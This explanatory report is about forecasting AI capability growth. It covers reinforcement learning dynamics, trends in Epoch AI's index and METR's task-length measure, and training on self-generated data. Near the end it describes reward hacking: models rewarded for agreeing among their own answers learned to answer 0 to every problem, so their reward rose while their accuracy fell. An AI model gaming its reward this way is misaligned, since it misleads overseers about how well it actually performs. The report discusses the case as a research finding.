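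In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model had to write programs that accept tapes containing a particular sequence of colors. It trained on 742 of these problems. Before RL, it solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. RL that rewarded only programs passing every test made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But this warm-up made it possible for the model to learn full solutions. When the researchers switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They saw similar jumps with another type of Manufactoria puzzle and with a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family.

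An average over many problems can also jump. In a second set of problems, the model had to write code that predicts where bouncing objects will be at a given time. The 6,000 training problems covered six kinds of scene, including rotating containers, gravity and several objects at once. The average pass rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to about 70% at around step 200. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the model starting to write working code for elastic collisions. All six kinds of scene need that code, so one missing skill probably held back the whole set. The 500 imaginary skills gave a smooth total because they were independent and started at different levels, but neither was true of these problems.

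*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports sudden transitions in models of up to 85 million parameters trained in an artificial world. Whether RL taught a model a new action depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a successful use of that action. Researchers could estimate this number before training. A formula fitted to 13 training recipes predicted the results of an omitted recipe if its settings lay between those of the others. It failed outside the fitted range, at lower learning rates and new model sizes.

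Other experiments show steadier improvement. *PRISM* (2026) followed coding problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 initial attempts, and their combined pass rate rose steadily during RL. The model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 16 times in a row about 44% of the time. The combined rate could also hide jumps on single problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), RL raised the average pass rate on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few questions tracked individually, pass rates barely changed on those the model had failed in all 50 initial attempts.

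### Partial credit, curricula and transfer

Partial credit can shorten the wait by letting a model learn before it produces a complete solution. But it did not remove the jump in the Manufactoria experiment, and it may not help if the problem is too hard. On another type of puzzle, which required adding colors to the front of the tape, the partial-credit score rose modestly and leveled off while the full pass rate stayed at zero.

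Another option is to make more attempts at each problem, which *BroRL* (2025) treats as a separate way to scale RL. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a group of 500 attempts contains a success about 5% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but each success still takes 10,000 attempts on average.

Practice on easier problems can shorten the slow start by raising $p$ before the model trains on the hard ones. If a solution needs ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 40% to 80% raises the chance of a complete solution from about one in 10,000 to 11%, which is high enough to end the slow start. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that RL can create complex abilities by improving the simpler ones they depend on.

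This works best when there are no large gaps in difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiplication in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps and measured its accuracy on 200 new problems of each length. The model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but it stayed at zero when it trained only on five-digit numbers.

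When the training mixture included problems of every length from three to nine digits, the model learned them in order of difficulty, with each length improving rapidly soon after the one before. When the mixture included only three, six and nine digits, six-digit problems took much longer to improve and accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal from easier problems, which fades as the model masters them. If the gaps in length are small, harder problems begin to provide a signal before that happens, but if the gaps are large, training stalls. Their theory covers only problems that differ in length, whereas real problems can be hard in many other ways.

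Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which practice problems will help. Sun and colleagues tried two training sequences that ended with the same Manufactoria problems. Their intermediate stages were similarly difficult, but one involved matching color patterns and the other treating colors as binary numbers. Only the pattern-matching practice led to mastery of the final problems, which also concern patterns.

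Skills that share parameters can also interfere with each other. In the system that Schaul and colleagues studied, improvement on one task could stall or reverse progress on another, so the system tended to learn one task at a time, with a plateau in between. With eight tasks, it went through several plateaus, and the time needed to escape them grew exponentially from one to the next. These were tiny systems with no pretraining, so the results show how interference can worsen a plateau but not how common this is in large language models.

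Transfer after a jump also has limits. The model that learned to simulate bouncing objects could solve 60% to 70% of problems that combined two familiar kinds of motion, compared with almost none before RL. On the same scenes, its pass rate fell from 70–85% at the basic level to single digits at the hard level. On paths that repeat exactly, which require a different approach, its pass rate stayed near zero.

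### Whether RL sharpens old abilities or adds new ones

If RL only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, a developer could in principle find every skill RL will produce by sampling the original model enough times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL works this way. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, measuring the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts.

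The RL-trained models did better in a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more of one mathematics benchmark before RL than after it. Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer in mathematics by luck, so the team read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school questions that the original model rarely answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution.

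Later evidence for this view is less clear. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RL. Its pass rate on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is mostly right, but coverage rose slightly, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues usually found. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 19. The developers canceled a longer run because of this result, although a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

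Experiments with meaningless rewards give stronger evidence that large gains from RL can come from abilities a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes RL on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random. Eight runs started from the same late pretraining checkpoint, which had an accuracy of 13.5%, and improved by an average of 26.8 points. Four reached between 59% and 77.5%. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the RL could not have taught the model arithmetic.

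A 2025 study of a method called ProRL, however, claims that longer RL can add new solutions. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes the study as showing continued improvement over thousands of training steps. According to Sun and colleagues, the study's evidence for new abilities comes from tasks the original model did poorly, particularly puzzles involving letter shapes. *What Broke & Why* notes that ProRL combines more training with a wider range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, and leaves open whether a similar combination would have changed its own result.

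The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RL at different points during pretraining. RL raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved within 32 attempts. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, RL still raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the 32-attempt rate. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the imitation stage. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in mathematics and found that the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

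*KARL* (2026) reports that using RL to teach models to search for information improved their results at every number of attempts, including on some problems that they had previously failed every time. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) clearly expanded the range of math problems that models could solve, but with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. The model studied the teacher's solutions and then practiced with RL. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

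These findings are easier to reconcile if RL's effect depends on the rest of the training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a rare behavior more common from discovering one that the model could not practically reach. It attributes discovery to combining rewards with search, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary RL often only makes rare behaviors more common. Sun and colleagues provide good evidence, though mostly from artificial problems, that RL can discover behaviors previously out of practical reach when partial credit guides the search.

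For forecasting, the distinction between a new ability and a sharpened one depends partly on how many attempts someone makes. If a model initially succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Most tests would record the skill as absent, and its later rise to 90% would look like a new ability. Someone who made 30,000 attempts beforehand would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and could call the same rise sharpening.

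### What repeated sampling can reveal

In the simple model, repeated sampling does reveal the skill before it becomes reliable, but only late in the wait if the number of attempts is modest:

| Training time | Pass rate in one attempt | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 92% |
| 10,004 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
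| 10,031 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of $p$, the remaining wait is roughly $1/p$, so a pass rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 units remain. The jump can therefore be forecast even though it is sudden. However, measuring such a small pass rate takes several thousand attempts, and a real model may not follow the equation.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent RL runs from the same original model tend to improve performance on the same problems. Results from models that have already had RL predict these gains better than signals available before training. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass rate over several attempts before RL generally did better after it. These findings suggest that much of what RL will improve is predictable, but they do not establish when a particular skill will improve suddenly.

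A model can fail every attempt in a test and still have the skill, if it succeeds too rarely for the test to detect. The Manufactoria model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, or 12,800 attempts in all. If its true pass rate had been one in 10,000 on every problem, it would still have had about a 28% chance of failing every time. It later mastered the problems when training gave partial credit.

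## What happened to capability trends as reinforcement learning grew

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and other companies soon released their own. After RL became a major source of ability, capability rose about twice as fast as before on the broadest available measure. The trend from the pretraining years did not predict this acceleration. The new pace has since been steady, so a forecast based only on data from after the change would have done well.

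The check is rough because these trends plot capability against date instead of compute. A faster yearly trend could come from RL, but also from higher spending, better data or longer reasoning.

### How Epoch AI's index works

A single benchmark rarely covers many years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles one that exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. Each model has an ability $\theta$, each benchmark has a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$, and the model's expected score is

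$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Epoch AI chooses the values that best match all the known scores. It then sets the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, models with 135, 145 and 155 points would score 12%, 50% and 88%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, they would score 0.2%, 2% and 12%. The first ten-point gain would raise the harder benchmark's score by about 2 percentage points and the second by about 10, although the index counts both gains equally.

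However, the size of a point depends on the model's assumptions. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points may not mean the same increase in intelligence at every level. If each point represented a smaller gain in capability higher up the scale, steady progress would appear to accelerate.

### The old trend and what followed

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared how well one straight line and two lines that meet at a break fitted the 17 record scores. The best-fitting break was on April 8, 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI reports as an increase of about 90%. After a penalty for their extra flexibility, the two lines still fitted better, both in the original data and in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending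 on the size of the penalty.

The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

Extending the old trend to September 2026 gives a score about 20 points below that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with 127.3 points, and adding 8.3 points a year would have brought the record to about 147 by September 2026. Epoch AI gave Astra 167, a level the old trend would not have reached until about the start of 2029. Epoch AI recalculates old scores in each edition of the index, but the differences are small compared with the 20-point gap. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, has 127.6 in a later edition.

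The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because the old trend was not very smooth. DeepMind's Gopher scored about 104 points in December 2021, and GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, scored 119. GPT-4 added seven points a year later, and the record then rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months. A line from Gopher to GPT-4 rises about 17 points a year, slightly faster than the pace after the break. Part of the acceleration may therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

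Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data, measuring how well it predicts the next six months, then adding another observation and repeating the test. It covers the index, METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics score and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. On the first three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so we can't conclude from these results that there was a clean break. Fitting separate lines also requires data from some reasoning models, so nobody could have used this method in 2023 to predict their arrival.

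Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The trend line for reasoning models begins 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. The table compares record-setting models with the non-reasoning line, extended at the same slope after February 2025.

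| Model | Release | Score | Old line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 145.2 | 22 |

The first reasoning models did not look like a clear break from the old trend. The old trend line's 90% range for a new record in September 2024 was 127 to 138 points, and o1-mini's score fell within it. But by December, o1 was well above the range.

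Scores have been easier to forecast on the new line. The record rose by about 15 points a year both between o1-mini and GPT-5 and between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Extending the line beyond Fable 5 gave a forecast of 165.3 points for September 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra came out that day and scored 167, inside the range. The forecast was for only three months ahead, and its range was as wide as seven months of progress. Still, these results suggest that one change of pace in 2024 describes the public record better than continual acceleration.

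### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or something else

Epoch AI cautions that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and long chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Two comparisons in its data help narrow down the cause.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7. Neither the passage of time nor a better pretrained model can explain this difference, which equals about a year of progress on the old trend line. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only about 18% more total training compute than V3.

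OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model from February 2025, was built without the new methods. It scored 137.6, two points above the old trend line and six below the new one. If higher spending and better data had caused the whole acceleration, GPT-4.5 should have benefited too. It is an imperfect control, though, because companies were by then putting much of their effort into reasoning models.

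Neither comparison separates the effect of RL from that of inference compute, because R1 also writes far more before it answers. Ord attributes most gains of this kind to longer reasoning. Either way, the improvement came from a source that pretraining curves did not include.

The acceleration is also clearest where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted those results best. Companies had not focused their RL on such restricted conditions, which may explain the result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, too few to detect a modest change.

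The trend looks similar when plotted against pretraining compute instead of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied several thousand models on six benchmarks. The models had all received some further training after pretraining, such as RL or training to follow instructions. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. That score followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. At $10^{24}$ operations, it was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

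To test whether the boundary moved, Zhang and colleagues divided open-weight models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and compared it with models from the next. If nothing had changed, 2% of the newer models should have beaten it. On four benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and general reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so newer models beat the old one more often than expected. The boundary for instruction following also shifted, but less.

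Models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics. The relationship between pretraining compute and final ability was therefore stable on knowledge tests, where later training added little, but not in mathematics, where it added a lot. This pattern fits RL on checkable answers as the cause, though other kinds of later training could also produce it. The study's compute axis excludes the compute used for RL. The study also compares the two periods only at amounts of pretraining compute found in both, so it tests whether the relationship is stable over time, not whether it extrapolates to larger models.

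### The length of tasks

METR measures AI agents' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each agent, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

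METR's original paper, whose authors include Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the trend again:

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
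| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both columns.) Both sets of tasks show an acceleration, but it is larger on the new set. Revising the test made the same models appear to have improved faster, because it cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214.

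In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. When the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, so the mistake cannot explain the acceleration.

A more serious difficulty is that METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, twice the record from two months before, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons had followed the long-run trend, doubling every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, the record would have been about two and a half hours by then. Even the bottom of the interval is twice that, which is good evidence that progress had been faster than the trend. But the interval is far too wide to determine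 whether the pace increased again in early 2026, and Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artifact. METR warns that no measurement above 16 hours is reliable with these tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. These are strong reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace 12 hours of professional work, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. However, an error that grew with task length would distort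 the trend, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's next set of results came in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This rate suggests that fast growth continued, but it gives no sign of further acceleration.

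Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This resembles the pattern in Epoch AI's data, where the clearest gains were on the kinds of problem that suit RL.

### A jump on one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out what to do. People can solve every environment. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

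These results all use the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environment. On the day of its release, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working information. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the standard one. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the March result would greatly overstate how much the models themselves improved.

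Epoch AI's index has no comparable jump, with the same three models at about 155, 162 and 167 points. Under the index's formula, a steady rise in points can still produce a jump on a single benchmark. A benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.5 would give these models scores of about 0.7%, 15% and 73%, roughly the pattern on ARC-AGI-3. That slope would be very steep, since a year's progress of 14 points would multiply the odds of success by about 1,000. Special training for environments of this kind could also have contributed to the jump.

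Whatever the cause, a forecaster could not have predicted the jump from the steady index alone. In March, the best score was so close to zero that nobody could reliably estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A forecaster could have expected the next models to be more capable overall without knowing that one would pass 60% on this benchmark within six months.

### Slowing or further acceleration in 2026

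The public trends show no slowing through November, but the small slowdown Ord expected in 2026 would be hard to detect. If the index's growth had slowed from 14 points a year to 12 at the start of 2026, the record in September would have been about 1.4 points lower. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single forecast, so the larger slowdown he expects from 2027 will be a better test.

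There is some evidence of the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

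The finding depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The slope appears steeper when the unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

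Epoch AI's scores show a similar acceleration for Anthropic but not for the industry. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 22 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record across all companies kept rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic began the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it with the record, so part of its acceleration was catching up. Its unreleased models may be evidence of a second acceleration across the industry, but other companies' unreleased models would have to show the same acceleration to confirm it.

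## Training on self-generated data

The public trends combine many sources of progress, so they cannot show what happens when a model trains on data it generates. Gains could compound, because a better model may produce better data for the next round. In most published experiments, the model improves quickly and then levels off or gets worse, often within a few rounds. With a few recent methods, models have kept improving for much longer.

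### The loop and its checker

Each round begins with problems that people supply or the model invents. The model attempts each problem several times, and something checks the attempts. The model then trains on those that pass, either by imitating them or through RL, and the updated model starts the next round. If people supply the problems and the correct answers, this is the ordinary RL described in earlier sections. The data is self-generated in a stronger sense when the model also writes the problems or judges the answers.

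The quality of self-generated training data depends heavily on how the answers are checked. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are less strict because a faulty program can pass them. Both checks run outside the model, so its mistakes do not affect their results. When a model grades its own answers, the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to mark it correct.

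Early warnings about self-generated data concerned training loops in which nothing checks the model's output. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, performance gradually declines, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on this risk, attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose one in every 1,000 phrases in human text is a particular phrase, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 phrases to train its successor. The phrase has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case the successor has no examples of it to learn from or pass on.

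Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can keep the real data. When the researchers added each round's synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it, collapse no longer occurred. But if each round adds as much synthetic text as there was real text at the start, only a tenth of the total is real after nine rounds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping the real data can prevent collapse, but for a model to improve by training on its own output, something must separate the better output from the worse.

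### A model of the gap

A simple model shows how far a loop might go when the model judges itself. Let $u$ be its skill at producing answers and $v$ its skill at checking them, measured on the same scale. Suppose that $u$ grows in proportion to the gap between them, and that checking improves as skill does:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=k(v-u),\qquad v=v_0+mu$$

Here $v_0$ is the checking ability of a model with no skill at producing answers, $m$ is the improvement in checking for each unit of skill gained, and $k$ sets the speed. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

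$$\frac{du}{dt}=k\left[v_0-(1-m)u\right]$$

If $m$ is below 1, skill catches up with checking ability and stops growing at $v_0/(1-m)$. With $v_0=0.3$, this plateau is 0.6 when $m$ is 0.5 and 3.0 when $m$ is 0.9, in arbitrary units. If $m$ is exactly 1, the gap between checking ability and skill stays constant, and skill grows at a steady rate. If $m$ is above 1, each gain in skill widens the gap, and skill grows exponentially.

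The table follows four models that start with no skill, with $k=1$ and $v_0=0.3$.

| Time | $m=0.5$ | $m=0.9$ | $m=1$ | $m=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 2.59 | 6.00 | 19.17 |

The last three columns are almost identical at first because all four models start with the same gap, $v_0$, and $m$ makes little difference until $u$ has grown. A few early measurements with an error of 10% would not be enough to distinguish a loop that will level off from one that will accelerate. The plateau is also very sensitive to $m$ when $m$ is close to 1. It is 3 when $m$ is 0.9 but 30 when $m$ is 0.99, so a small error in estimating $m$ can make the forecast wrong by a factor of ten. $m$ might also change as the model improves.

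*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang et al., 2025) uses similar equations to describe real training. It measures a model's skill by the model's uncertainty about its answers, and its checking ability by its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Over ten rounds, one small model's accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 30% to 45%, and the gap between the two measures narrowed. Curves that level off exponentially fitted the uncertainties well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

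The curve was smooth, but the researchers fitted it to all ten rounds after training. They also assumed from the start that answering improves faster than checking ($m$ below 1). The good fit supports that assumption for these small models over ten rounds, but it is weak evidence about better models. They suggest using the first few rounds to decide how long to train, which would involve forecasting.

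The equations also imply that outside help with checking should raise the plateau. When the researchers added answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, final accuracy on those mathematics problems rose by only about one percentage point. The result was similar whether they added the answers at the start, throughout or near the end.

### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the generation–verification gap without training the model. The model generated 128 answers to each question and judged every one. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the model keeps 30 of those and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the largest possible gain, which is 60 points here, to give one third.

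With some methods of judging, the relative gap on mathematics questions rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the smallest models had no positive gap with almost every method. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, although the slope differs between model families. This is one of the few direct links between pretraining and self-improvement. If the relationship holds for larger models, a developer could use it to estimate how much a new model would gain from one round of judging itself, but Song and colleagues did not test such a forecast.

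The pattern also depended on the task. On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model had no gap, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family had a gap of 17 points. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, but still seems to require reasoning ability that the smaller models lacked. The researchers tested no size in between, so the change could have been gradual or sudden.

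*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar difference on logic puzzles. Self-training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but raised a 4-billion-parameter model's by a relative 31%. The paper suggests that a model needs an initial accuracy of about 30% before its own judgements help more than they mislead. If so, self-training could start to work only above a threshold, even though pretraining loss falls smoothly, but three or four model sizes are too few to locate that threshold.

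A large initial gap does not guarantee continued improvement. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to identify rare correct answers, so that training made those answers even rarer.

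### A model that rewards agreement

A model can also judge its answers by taking a vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times, and RL rewarded every attempt that gave the most common answer. This makes the right answer more likely if, for example, it appears 14 times and the most common wrong answer appears nine times, but it makes the wrong answer more likely if those numbers are reversed. The method can therefore improve average accuracy while the model's most common answer is right on most problems.

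At first, training on self-generated data roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems from mathematics contests. When the model trained on 17,398 hard problems, it initially improved about as fast as a model that received the true answers. But after 400 to 600 training steps, its accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while the other model continued to improve gradually. Its training reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because it had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees that its answers agree.

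This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a clear case. By step 846 of similar training on science questions, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other models trained by majority vote, although a version that also used rephrased questions remained stable.

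The collapse is easy to explain in hindsight. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that this kind of reward drives a model toward its most likely initial answer, whether or not that answer is correct. But nobody forecast the step at which accuracy would peak, and the early results gave little reason to expect a collapse. The gap model could not have predicted the collapse either, because in that model a loop that starts below its plateau can only rise toward it.

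Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Holding back 1% of the problems, with their true answers, was enough to identify when performance peaked and stop training there. Taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model made training more stable, with similar performance. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and achieved results comparable to ordinary RL on the whole set. The first remedy requires true answers from an outside source, and the second prevents the model that supplies the votes from improving. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described it as unsettled when training without correct answers works.

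### Models that invent their own problems

In self-play for language models, the model writes the problems as well as the answers. The best-known example is *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025). The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the correct output. The model then practices three kinds of task, with Python checking each answer: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples.

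RL also trains the model to propose useful problems. A problem earns no reward if the model always solves it or never does. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the success rate, so a problem solved in one attempt out of four earns 0.75. This steers the model toward hard problems that it can sometimes solve, and their difficulty can rise as the model improves.

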